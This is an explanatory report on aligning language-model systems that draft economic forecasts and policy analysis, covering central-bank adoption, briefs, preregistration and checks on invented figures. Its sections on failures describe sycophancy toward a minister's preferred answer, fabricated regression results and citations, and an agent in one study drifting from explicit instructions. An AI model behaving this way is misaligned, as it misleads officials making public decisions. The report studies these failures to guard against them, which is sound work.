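# Aligning AI systems that draft economic analysis and forecasts for policymakers

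## What these systems do and what it means to align them

Central banks, treasuries and finance ministries regularly produce forecasts of growth and inflation, estimates of what a tax change would cost, and briefings for decisions on interest rates. Language models now do part of this work. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to summarise documents, answer questions and write prose or computer code on request. A *drafting system* is a language model, together with its tools and instructions, that produces economic analysis or forecasts for officials. The *client* is the minister, board or official who asks for the analysis and will use it. Aligning a drafting system means making its conclusions depend on the evidence and the question, regardless of the answer the client hopes for, and keeping the uncertainty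 and assumptions visible to the client.

### How a paper reaches a decision

In an invented case, a finance minister wants to know whether an investment tax credit would pay for itself. Such a credit lets firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. It pays for itself if, over some number of years, the extra investment it causes raises at least as much tax as the credit gives away.

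Staff start with data such as past investment, tax receipts, prices and interest rates. A statistical office publishes an early estimate of a quarter's investment and revises it as fuller returns arrive, sometimes for years. Economists call a series as it stood on a given date a *data vintage*. Two analysts using different vintages can have different numbers for the same quarter without either having made a mistake.

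Next comes a model, which here can be a single line. Let *c* be the rate of the credit, *I* the investment that firms would have made anyway, Δ*I* the extra investment, and *r* the tax that each extra euro of investment eventually brings in, in today's money. The credit pays for itself if

*r* × Δ*I* ≥ *c* × (*I* + Δ*I*).

The right-hand side includes *I* because the treasury pays the credit on all machines, since it cannot tell which ones firms would have bought anyway. Suppose the credit is 10% and firms would have invested €100 billion without it. To break even, the credit must lead firms to invest another €50 billion if *r* is 0.30, or another €20 billion if *r* is 0.60.

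No statistical office publishes *r*, so staff have to use judgement to estimate it. They choose how many years of revenue to count and decide whether a study of another country's credit applies to their own. They may also adjust the model's result for something it leaves out, such as a large car plant that is about to close. An economist then writes a draft, colleagues and senior officials review it, and the minister receives a page or two, with detail lost at each step. The minister decides based on a sentence like "the credit would probably recover half its cost", which doesn't give enough information to work out *r*.

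A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present or just-ended period that staff make before the official figure is out. A *conditional forecast* holds only if stated assumptions come true, as in "inflation will be 2.1% next year if the policy rate stays at 3%." A hurried summary can easily omit the condition and report only that "inflation will be 2.1% next year," which is a different claim.

### Where language models come in

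Central banks used machine learning (programs that find patterns in data instead of following fixed rules) well before they had chatbots. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes one of these older methods, the random forest. A random forest is not a language model. It combines many decision trees, each of which learns from a different part of the data and repeatedly splits it by some characteristic. The Czech National Bank has used one since 2023 to nowcast GDP from dozens of early indicators, including electricity consumption and truck traffic. On the same data and the same forecasting day, its average error was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for economists who combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central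 bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

The difference matters a good deal for alignment because a language model receives the request itself, and the request's wording, hints and letterhead can all affect the output. A random forest receives only columns of numbers, which don't show who commissioned the forecast or what the governor would like it to show. Given the same columns, a trained forest produces the same forecast for every client, although the people who pick the indicators can still favor one result. BIS researchers have also adapted the transformer, the network design behind language models, to forecast GDP, inflation and unemployment from numerical series. A model of that sort shares its architecture with a chatbot but receives no written request.

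Central banks are using or testing language models at nearly every step from data to draft. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues collected examples in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, written for a March 2026 bulletin of the Irving Fisher Committee, a network of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS. Denmark's central bank uses language models to read job advertisements and track which skills employers want. The central bank of the Philippines found that indicators built from domestic news can improve its inflation forecasts. The Bank of Italy tested model-written and human-written summaries of its Economic Bulletin, and better-educated readers who knew the publication tended to prefer the human-written ones.

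The larger change is the *agent*, a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running code and searching for data on its own. Araujo and colleagues describe a sample workflow for retrieving statistics, drawing on work at the European Central Bank and the Bank of Thailand. A user asks for last year's inflation in Germany and Thailand. One agent rewrites the question with the year spelled out, a second splits it into a query for each country, and a third turns each query into a database request. Other agents can evaluate the quality of the result and write the answer.

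Agents can now do the estimation as well. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) presents a framework that lets an off-the-shelf coding agent do econometrics for central bankers. The agent reads plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library. These set out the institution's accepted methods, which leaves the agent less room to improvise. A single drafting system with such an agent could fetch the investment data, estimate how firms respond to tax credits, and write the minister's page.

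### How far adoption has gone

The figures on use come mostly from central banks, and they need some care because surveys measure different things. When the Irving Fisher Committee asked central banks in autumn 2024 how much they discussed AI and machine learning for internal use, 33% said extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all, according to the BIS. Discussion is a weak measure of use, and the question did not separate language models from other machine learning methods such as random forests. The BIS also reported that committee members were experimenting with generative AI, which produces new text or images, for information retrieval, programming and data analytics, but that many were still in the initial phase of adoption.

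A year later, more than 60% of central banks that replied to the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank, said that AI tools did not yet support their core operations. Those that did use AI used it mainly for basic work such as summarising data or scanning markets, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. OMFIF's own account, *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), attributes the gap between institutions to capability, because some have data scientists and secure systems in-house while others have small teams and tight budgets.

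For its *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), the trade publication Central Banking asked 31 central bank economics departments how much AI was affecting their work. The average score was three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. The share of departments reporting "little impact" was the lowest since the question was introduced in 2023, and some reported a "major impact" for the first time, according to Central Banking's *AI impact and usage growing in central bank economics departments* (2026). Economists still prefer to forecast with time-series models, which project a series from past data, and semi-structural models, which take their structure from economic theory and their coefficients from data. They use AI and machine learning alongside these models, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026). The sample is small,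 the departments scored themselves, and a score of three does not show whether a language model drafted anything that a governor read.

Most central banks now also have recommendations on AI use and some organisational structure to oversee it, according to preliminary results that Araujo and colleagues report from the Irving Fisher Committee's repeat survey in early 2026. Skilled staff and suitable computing remain hard to secure. The committee's latest report, Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), appeared on 28 October. The same day, CEO Magazyn Polska's *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (2026) relayed the BIS's finding that central banks see the largest impact of AI in cybersecurity and expect much less in monetary policy. Research at the Bank of Canada is consistent with this. Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) review it in *Integrating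 Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* and conclude that most of it makes no intensive use of AI beyond machine learning in forecasting and text analysis.

There is much less evidence on treasuries and finance ministries than on central banks. It consists of single cases, interviews and announcements, with no survey of economics departments comparable to those of central banks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined 200 uses of AI across 11 government functions in September 2025, as CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government* notes. According to RegFollower's summary, it found that AI was used less in policymaking than in internal operations and public services, and that generative AI was less common than older techniques. On public finance, slides from PEMPAL (2025), a network of public finance officials, describe applications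 foreseen almost everywhere but actual use in a few domains. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) titles its section on results "An elusive impact".

Adoption ranges from quite advanced to not started. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority forecasts GDP with machine learning whose logic officials can inspect, and Korea's dBrain+ links 63 systems and agencies for fiscal analysis, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. An official interviewed for Global Government Forum's *Future of the finance ministry* described even the collection of GDP data as "very manual". Russia's finance ministry plans to integrate AI fully into its main work by the next budget cycle, Infox.ru reported in *Минфин готовит ИИ к полноценной работе в бюджетном процессе* (2026).

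### What alignment means for this job

In AI research generally, alignment means roughly that a system does what people intend. For a drafting system, that intention needs to be specified, because the client may want both to learn the truth about the tax credit and to announce the credit in the spring.

A workable definition of alignment has three conditions. First, the conclusion depends on the evidence and the stated question, so it may change when new data arrive but not because of which answer the minister prefers. Second, the paper reports how uncertain the conclusion is in terms the client can use. Third, the client can see what the analysis assumed, including the choices nobody thought to ask about. A minister can still set assumptions, for example by asking, "What would the credit cost if firms responded strongly?" An aligned system answers the question and labels the strong response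 as the minister's premise, so that readers do not mistake it for a finding.

A system can produce poor analysis because it lacks skill or because it lacks integrity, and the two problems need different remedies. A system that lacks skill picks the wrong price index or misreads a table. Its errors need not favour anyone, and a better model or better tools will reduce them. A system that lacks integrity gives an answer that suits the client or makes the work look more complete than it was, even though it could have produced the sound answer and would have done so under a neutral request. "Integrity" here describes the output and implies nothing about motives inside the model. More skill does not fix this problem and may make it worse, since a more capable system builds a more persuasive case for whichever conclusion it favours.

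AI systems have clearly become more skilled fast. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's top White House economist, told Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Robot economists' rise*, that if he ran the Council of Economic Advisers today he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff members. He thinks the worry about invented facts is out of date, provided that fact-checking agents review the work. This is one experienced user's judgement, and it is plausible for routine analysis, but it concerns factual accuracy. A fact-checking agent can confirm that a study exists and that it gives *r* as 0.60. Deciding whether to use 0.60 in the minister's paper when another study gives 0.30 requires a different kind of judgement.

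Four failures are worth knowing by name.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want. The minister's office writes that it needs "analysis in support of the credit", and the model bases its draft on the more generous study. The office didn't ask for a false number, but it never sees the different paper it would have received without that phrase.

A fabrication is a figure, source or result that a model presents as real although it does not exist or no one computed it. It looks the same as the real material around it. A reader can look up an invented citation and find that it does not exist, but an agent that reports the result of a regression it never ran gives the reader only a plausible coefficient, with nothing to look up.

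A paper can contain hidden assumptions even when every source is real and every calculation is correct. For example, counting the revenue from the tax credit over a longer period raises *r*. If *r* rises from 0.30 to 0.60, the break-even point falls from €50 billion of new investment to €20 billion. A draft that mentions only the €20 billion has largely made the decision for the minister. Human economists do this too, but an agent can make dozens of such choices in an afternoon, in code that the reviewer may never open.

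Validation can also come too late. If a tax credit becomes law this year, the revenue data needed to check the forecast arrive over the next ten years. By then the ministry has replaced the model several times and has probably moved on to another tax. A system can therefore keep producing bad forecasts for a long time if the only test is to compare them with what eventually happens.

### What makes the setting hard

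Economic advice to governments offers few checks as quick and clear as the tests that programmers can run on code written by a language model. The client also holds most of the power. It commissions the paper, often has a preferred answer, and can ask again if the first draft disappoints. Human staff face this pressure too, but their professional reputations, colleagues and sometimes statutory independence help them resist it. A drafting system has only its training and its brief, which the client's office may well have written, and it cannot be held accountable for the paper afterwards.

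Economists also cannot test a nationwide policy the way doctors test a drug. A medical trial can give a drug to half of its patients, but a country either introduces a nationwide credit this year or does not, and nobody observes the alternative. Thirty years of quarterly data provide only 120 observations, with a handful of recessions among them. Chapman and colleagues point out that changes in the training data behind AI tools make past results hard to replicate, so a ministry may be unable to reproduce last year's analysis even with last year's figures. A second opinion may also add less than it appears to, because two ministries that consult the same underlying model do not have independent views. Araujo and colleagues warn that content could become more alike across institutions and lead to correlated decisions.

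Statistical offices revise their figures, so the outcome used to judge a forecast can change. Suppose a nowcast puts growth at 0.4%, the first official figure is 0.1%, and two years later the statistical office settles on 0.4%. Whether the nowcast was good depends on which official figure it is compared with, and a board that had to act in the meantime had only the first.

Finally, officials act on forecasts, and their actions change what happens. If a central bank's staff forecast 4% inflation, the board raises interest rates, and inflation comes in at 2%, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been sound and prompted the board to act. An outsider cannot tell which without knowing the path of interest rates that the staff assumed. According to Central Banking's *Economics 2026* (2026), most of the key projection models in the survey capture policy rates, but the departments rarely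 disclose their policy rate forecasts alongside their scenarios.

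## Choosing the task and writing the brief

A ministry that wants a paper on the investment tax credit can give some of the work to an AI system and keep the rest. The tasks differ in how soon someone would notice a mistake and how much work it would take to find it. A colleague can catch a wrong investment figure in a minute by checking the statistical office's website, but a wrong revenue forecast may go unnoticed for five years.

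*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "verifiability" to describe how hard and costly it is to validate a result. It argues that a task with low verifiability needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Deeper checks also cost more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a progression from spotting obvious errors to recomputing the result independently, cross-checking it against outside sources and consulting an expert. If an economist needs two days to check an estimate that would have taken two days to produce, delegating it saves the ministry no time.

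### Which tasks to hand over

A reasonable division of labour, with the easiest work to check at the top, looks like this:

| Task | When an error would show | What the system may do alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a published figure | Within minutes, against the source | Fetch the figure with its source, date and vintage | Confirm that it is the right series and spot-check a sample |
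| Coding a text (sorting passages into categories) | Within days, once someone codes a sample by hand | Apply written rules to the whole collection | Write the rules, code the sample and settle borderline cases |
| Estimating an effect | Possibly never | Write and run code for an approved design, and list every choice made on the way | Choose the quantity and the comparison, approve the design and arrange an independent rerun |
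| Forecasting | When the outcome arrives, months or years later | Update the data and run approved models | Set the assumptions, answer for any adjustment and file the forecast for later scoring |
| Recommending | Often never, because nobody observes the rejected policy | Set out the options against stated criteria | Choose the options and criteria, decide, and sign |

Even retrieval needs some engineering. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret product experiments. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and ordinary fixed code computes every number in the report's tables and figures. The developers had hoped to automate decisions, but 45% of requests were for existing results. When they connected the same agent to a question-and-answer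 forum, where it had no template to fill and no computed result to cite, its answers became noticeably less accurate. A ministry can divide the work the same way, with the model picking the investment series and a database query fetching the number. A person still has to check the model's choice, because it might pick investment in buildings when the credit covers only machines.

Estimation is harder to check because rerunning the code reveals arithmetic errors but not a poor choice of method. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), models analysed the same data ten times under each set-up. Their code was almost always valid in form, so a reviewer who checked only whether it ran would have passed nearly all of it. But the code differed in how it sorted records, treated missing values and decided which records to include, and the estimates varied in sign and size.

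How much checking a task needs also depends on the stakes. Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on analytical quality, scales checks to the risk and complexity of the work. By that standard, a spot check may be enough for a growth figure in a routine briefing, but the same figure in a budget needs a full recomputation. The book also requires someone other than the analyst to formally assure the analysis, even for quick jobs.

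### The IMF staff-report test

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tested language models on a task that lies between coding a text and giving an opinion. Its economists hold talks with each member country, usually every year, and write a staff report that should explain, among other things, how the country's financial sector and the rest of its economy affect each other. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) gave several OpenAI models a questionnaire and 543 of these reports, from 2016 to 2019 and 2022 to 2024, and compared the models' answers with those of economists who had filled in the same questionnaire.

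The questionnaire had 40 yes-or-no questions and ratings from 1 to 4, in steps of 0.1, for the baseline analysis, the assessment of risks, and the link from those risks to policy advice. Economists' answers to the yes-or-no questions exist only from 2022 onwards. Ganum and Atashbar treated ratings of 3 or more as high and lower ratings as low, and counted a model's rating as accurate when it was in the same category as the economists' rating. On the 2024 reports, o1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reached 71 to 75% accuracy on ratings and matched the economists on 76 to 81% of the yes-or-no questions. Their overall rating matched the economists' exactly in no more than 5% of reports, but was within half a point in 66 to 74%.

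An accuracy of 75% means little unless we know what a trivial rule, such as giving every report the same rating, would have scored. We can calculate that from the published tables. In 2022 the older GPT-4o gave a high rating to every report that the economists had rated high, so all its errors, 73% of the reports, were high ratings for reports that the economists had rated low. Only one in four of its high ratings was right, so the economists had rated about 24% of the reports high. Answering "low" every time would therefore have scored about 76% in 2022, while the best model scored 59%. In 2024 the economists rated about 54% of reports high, so the best constant answer would have scored only about 54%, and the newer models did clearly better.

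The models mostly erred by rating reports too high. They gave fewer low ratings than the economists did, and 29% of o1's high ratings in 2024 went to reports that the economists had rated low. An office that used such a model to find weak reports would miss many of them. The models also took open-ended questions too literally. One question asked whether a report covered financial policies outside a given list, and the models often answered yes because the report mentioned deposit insurance or crypto regulation. The economists generally answered no because they did not consider such mentions substantive. Ganum and Atashbar saw no significant fabrication.

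These models are all more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Any new system's score is also worth comparing with the score from always giving the same answer.

### Reading agreement with experts

Whether 80% agreement on yes-or-no questions is good depends on how often two economists would agree with each other, which Ganum and Atashbar do not report. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-technology papers report their use of human labellers, two people gave the same answer 79.2% of the time and the best model matched people 79.9% of the time, so the model agreed with a person about as often as another person did. If two people had agreed 95% of the time, 79.9% would have been a reason not to use the model for that task.

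Raw percentages also flatter everyone when one answer is common. Suppose 90% of passages deserve a "no". Two coders who answer at random in that proportion will agree on 82% of passages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Coders who agree on 85% of those passages disagree on 15%. Chance alone would produce 18% disagreement, so their alpha is only about 0.17.

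Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used this measure on 14 text-coding tasks from political science. They coded 100 texts per task themselves and had 13 language models apply the same written rules. On the seven tasks where the three humans agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the humans' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models and humans mostly had difficulty with the same texts.

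Agreement with experts therefore measures fitness only where the experts agree among themselves. Where they don't, a model may score low because the rule is vague, and a high score shows only that it matched one defensible reading. The first remedy is to improve the rule. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. The coders had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably reach higher agreement.

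This suggests that a ministry should have two economists independently code a small random sample of texts before any model codes the full collection. If the economists often disagree, the coding rules need work. Once the rules are clear, several models can code further samples, and the economists can focus on the texts where the models differ. This approach does not apply to forecasts or estimates of effects, because experts can agree on those and all be wrong.

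### What a brief contains

Under the AQuA Book, the analyst writes down the question, its scope and its constraints, and the commissioner signs the document. When an AI system drafts the analysis, much of that document also becomes the prompt. A good brief has six parts.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the analysis sets out to estimate. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six questions. One question was how trading volume had changed. It didn't specify a measure, so some agents used dollars and others used shares. That choice explained 95% of the variance in the answers. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but at most a quarter of a point among agents that used the same measure. Both measures are defensible, and only the client knows which one is relevant to the decision.

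The *horizon* is the period over which effects count. The *comparison case* is what would happen without the policy, which may be current law or some other use of the money. If the paper will end in a recommendation, the brief should also list the policies under consideration. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) advises researchers to do this before they collect data. *Permitted data* covers sources, vintages and a rule for which outside studies to include.

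*Conditioning assumptions* are premises the analysis takes as given, such as a path for interest rates. Some are statistical. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compares seven prompts, the fullest of which states the target, the estimation procedure and an assumption called conditional ignorability. For the tax credit, the assumption would be that firms that claimed an earlier credit would have invested as much without it as non-claimants alike in size, sector and other recorded features. This is doubtful, since firms that already plan to buy machines have the most reason to claim. Stating the assumption in the brief lets an official object before the work starts.

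The sixth part of the brief is the *contrary finding*, the result that would count against the policy. If the client cannot name one, they are asking for advocacy rather than analysis.

A brief that fixes only the estimand leaves many analytical choices open. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, each with its estimand fixed in advance. Valid runs on the same data still reached opposite conclusions. When they gave the agents one human team's documented method, the estimates clustered around that team's result. A detailed brief makes answers more consistent, but a brief that specifies the wrong method will produce consistently wrong answers.

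### Two briefs for one tax credit

Suppose the ministry's 10% credit would start in January 2028. The minister's office could commission the paper in either of these ways.

| Part | Neutral brief | Slanted brief | What the difference does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | "Estimate the net effect on revenue over five years: extra tax receipts minus credits paid, in today's money." | "Show that the credit pays for itself." | The slanted wording gives the answer, so a negative estimate looks like a failure to do the job. |
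| Horizon | "Count 2028 to 2032." | "Use a suitable period." | The drafter can lengthen the period until receipts catch up with costs. |
| Comparison case | "Compare with current tax law, including the investment firms would make anyway." | "Compare with the weak investment of recent years." | Any ordinary recovery in investment now looks like the work of the credit. |
| Permitted data | "Use the tax and investment data published by 1 December 2026, and every study that meets the attached criteria." | "Draw on successful credits abroad." | The slanted wording selects studies by their results. |
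| Conditioning assumptions | "Take growth and interest rates from the ministry's autumn forecast. Estimate how firms respond." | "Assume that firms respond strongly." | The main thing to find out has become a premise. |
| Contrary finding | "If the whole range of estimates is below zero, report that the credit does not pay for itself. If the range includes zero, report that the evidence does not settle it." | (none) | No result can count against the credit. |

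A neutrally worded brief can still bias the result. The five-year horizon makes the credit look worse because a longer one would count more of the revenue. A careful official would also request a ten-year figure, before seeing either number. In experiments on slanted wording by Bertran and colleagues, asking for supporting results moved a system's conclusion much more than merely remarking that the hypothesis was plausible.

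### Why the brief comes before the results

One reason to fix these choices early is that running more tests makes a false positive more likely. If a credit has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will wrongly show one 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analysts used to run few tests because each took hours. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) points out that another run with AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether irrelevant numbers sway language models, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. At Meta, Daley and colleagues found users asking the agent whether any seven-day stretch of their experiment showed a significant result.

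A reviewer who sees only the finished paper may be unable to detect such a search. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas drew different conclusions from the same data, and neither AI nor human reviewers found major errors in the analyses. A dated plan gives the reviewer something to compare the paper with. Vaccaro's template records the outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting it, along with the exact model version, the full prompt and the number of prompts tried beforehand. For text coding, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds the rules for reading the model's output and the list of eligible models. The UK Treasury's revised evaluation guidance also recommends registering evaluation plans in advance, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*.

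Agents do not reliably follow written plans. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had an agent search for a better way to tune one method of combining euro area growth forecasts. The instructions included "Do not try to combine with other methods" but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. In all three searches the agent drifted towards other methods. It could not change how the search scored forecasts, because that code was off limits. Restricting access applies the same principle. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), the agents that rebuild a dataset may not estimate the effect of interest, and another agent fixes the list of alternative analyses before any agent runs one. A ministry could withhold the tax receipts from the agent that prepares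 the data until an official has signed the design.

This protection is only partial when the data are old. The economists who write the plan have read earlier studies of tax credits, and the model was probably trained on those studies too. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data they were given.

Fixing the plan also has a drawback. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) notes that preregistration rules out reporting on quantities that became interesting only after someone had explored the data. Among Shin's three runs, the one that strayed furthest from its assignment produced the best forecasts. On data from 2017 to 2025, which the agent had not used, that run's typical error was 19% lower than that of a simple average. The run that stayed closest to its assignment did 9% worse than the average. Three runs are weak evidence,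 but holding the agent strictly to its assignment would have ruled out the best result.

Analysts usually allow exploration but label it. Planned analysis is confirmatory and is used to answer the client's question. Anything that staff think of after seeing results is exploratory and should be treated as a lead for further work. Daley and colleagues apply the same distinction at Meta, where staff may look anywhere when debugging but should base a launch decision on criteria set before the experiment began. If the ministry's staff notice halfway through that only small firms seem to respond to the credit, they can report it, leave the headline estimate unchanged, and test the idea on the next year's tax returns. The label has to remain when the analysis is cut to one page, so it belongs in the sentence that reports the finding: "An unplanned comparison suggests that small firms respond more."

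## Checking that the figures and sources are real

A good brief specifies what a paper should estimate, but it doesn't ensure that the numbers in the draft have real sources. Suppose the paper on the investment tax credit gives firms' spending on machinery last year as €103.4 billion, and cites a study of an earlier credit that put *r*, the tax that each extra euro of investment brings in, at 0.45. Either number could be correct, slightly off or invented, and a reader couldn't tell which from the draft alone.

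### Why wrong numbers look right

A language model produces a number the same way it produces a word. Given "Germany's economy grew last year by", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation and picks one of the more likely ones. If the training text repeated the correct figure many times, the model will probably produce it. If the text rarely mentioned the figure, or gave several versions, the probability is spread over many plausible growth rates, and the model still picks one. As Data Stewards, a website on open data, explains, these systems predict plausible outputs from patterns and do not verify whether a number is exact. A model with access to a search engine or database can look the figure up, but it may skip that step, and readers can't tell from the sentence whether it did.

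This also explains why the errors tend to be small. In the training text, "0.3%" and "1.1%" often follow a phrase about German growth, while "40%" hardly ever does. Human reviewers screen figures in a similar way, by asking whether they seem about right, so they are least likely to question the errors a model is most likely to make. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), by the IMF's chief statistician, argues that close but incorrect numbers are for this reason more dangerous than wildly wrong ones.

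Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, describes a model that gave a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's October 2024 data had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts certain financial assets. The model's figure matches neither, but few readers would have questioned it. Tebrake's biggest fear is that people will use such tools because they are easy, see plausible results and ignore the disclaimer.

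Models invent citations in the same way, since an author's name, a title and a journal can each be likely without belonging together. Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023) reports a test of GPT-3.5 on economics topics in which more than 30% of the citations it suggested did not exist, and its accuracy fell as the questions became more specific. That model is long obsolete, so the percentage is only of historical interest.

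### The IMF's growth-rate test

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) measured how often ChatGPT gets official statistics right. They asked it for a table of growth rates in the G7 economies for 2018 to 2025, using the latest edition of the IMF's World Economic Outlook. According to Conversable Economist, an economics blog that quotes the results, the answers were correct 34% of the time when they entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, and 17% when they entered it once in each of ten new conversations. When they loaded the publication itself into a conversation and entered the prompt five times, accuracy was 14%.

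The percentages are probably shares of individual growth rates, because 34% of ten prompts is not a whole number. A complete table has 56 rates, one for each of seven countries in each of eight years.

The differences between the three set-ups are weak evidence. The 34% and the 14% each come from a single conversation, where a model often repeats what it has already written, so one good or bad first table could account for most of either score. The 17% is a better guide to what someone would have got from a single fresh request. The 14% does show that a model can have the right document and still give numbers that differ from it.

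Neither the IMF's summary nor the blog gives the version of ChatGPT tested. Kroese described what appears to be the same test in December 2025, so the model is at least a year old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current models. Current systems are much better at reading long documents and running searches, so they would probably score far higher. A ministry can test its own system in an afternoon by repeating the same kind of request for its own country's statistics, starting a new conversation each time.

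The Market Research Society, a British professional body, ran a smaller trial in which it asked several chatbots and search tools for the United Kingdom's GDP in 1973. It assumed that only a few specialist websites would have the answer. Most of the tools failed, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, but one question is too few to rank them. The society's report, *Inaccuracies of Generative AI Based Tools for Extracting Data*, adds that readers are likely to take good vocabulary and grammar as a sign that the answer is correct.

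### What a model retains of economic history

The IMF's test gives a success rate but does not show where the wrong numbers come from. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) examined the errors in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They used the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 without search or other tools, so every answer had to come from training. They asked for four US series quarter by quarter, ten times for each quarter, and averaged the answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

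| Series | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation, over four quarters | 1.46 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth, quarterly at an annual rate | 3.68 | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth, quarterly at an annual rate | 13.45 | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The model did well on unemployment, which changes slowly, and missed most of the quarterly swings in industrial production. The larger errors for early decades may reflect a shortage of training text from before the internet, but the economy was also more volatile then, and smoothed answers miss by more when the true values fluctuate. For most of the series, errors also roughly doubled over the year before the model's training data ended in April 2024. Ministers usually ask about the latest quarters, so answering from training alone does the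 most harm there.

Repeating a question and checking whether the answers agree is a poor way to verify a figure. The model's inflation figures for quarters before 1990 were often half a percentage point to a full point too high, yet its ten answers for each quarter barely differed.

Crane and colleagues identified two ways in which the model mixed up real data. One was to blend the first release of a figure with its later revisions. For GDP growth from 1980 to 2019, they looked for the weighted average of the two official figures that best matched the model's answers. When they asked for the fully revised figure, the result was

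answer ≈ 0.59 × revised figure + 0.41 × first release.

When asked for the first release, the model gave answers that on average put a weight of 0.66 on the first release and 0.34 on the revised figure. Suppose the statistical office first reported growth of 1% and later revised it to 3%. The model would answer about 1.7% on average when asked for the first release and about 2.2% to the other question, although the office never published either number. Individual answers typically differed from these averages by about 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer who compares such an answer with the current database will see a modest gap and may well attribute it to a revision.

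The other error was to blend neighbouring periods, though the evidence for this is weaker. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything that happened after the quarter in question, and checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter, meaning the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. A simple comparison found no relation. After they controlled for growth in the current and earlier quarters and for the forecasters' expectation, a surprise of one percentage point was associated with a shift in the model's answer of about 0.27 points for 1960 to 1989 and 0.16 points for 1990 to 2024, excluding the pandemic year 2020. Over the whole period, with 2020 included, the relation disappeared. They call the evidence preliminary. If the effect is real, the model will understate growth in the last good quarter before an unexpected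 downturn, which would make it harder to date the turning points that most interest economists. It would also make a model look more accurate than it is in tests on past data, as a later section discusses.

### The Hawaii electricity report

In 2026 Michael Roberts, an economist at the University of Hawaiʻi, and Ethan Hartley, a doctoral student, wrote a paper on the state's electricity supply. The university's economic research organisation, UHERO, published it. Roberts and Hartley concluded that the island of Oʻahu needed no additional power plants and that solar energy would cost customers less. The utility Hawaiian Electric was planning to upgrade one of its plants, and the governor was promoting a new gas plant by the Japanese company JERA, so some readers had good reason to look for mistakes in the paper.

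Hawaiian Electric found an error in the paper, which put the price of power from large solar farms at 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to the local news site Civil Beat (2026), that was the price in 2018, and the current price is 21 to 23 cents. Roberts thanked the company, published a correction and said that the overall findings were unaffected. But he had used data invented by an AI system in the correction. Harriman-Pote (2026) reports in *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* that the corrected text described solar prices as flat to falling when they had doubled.

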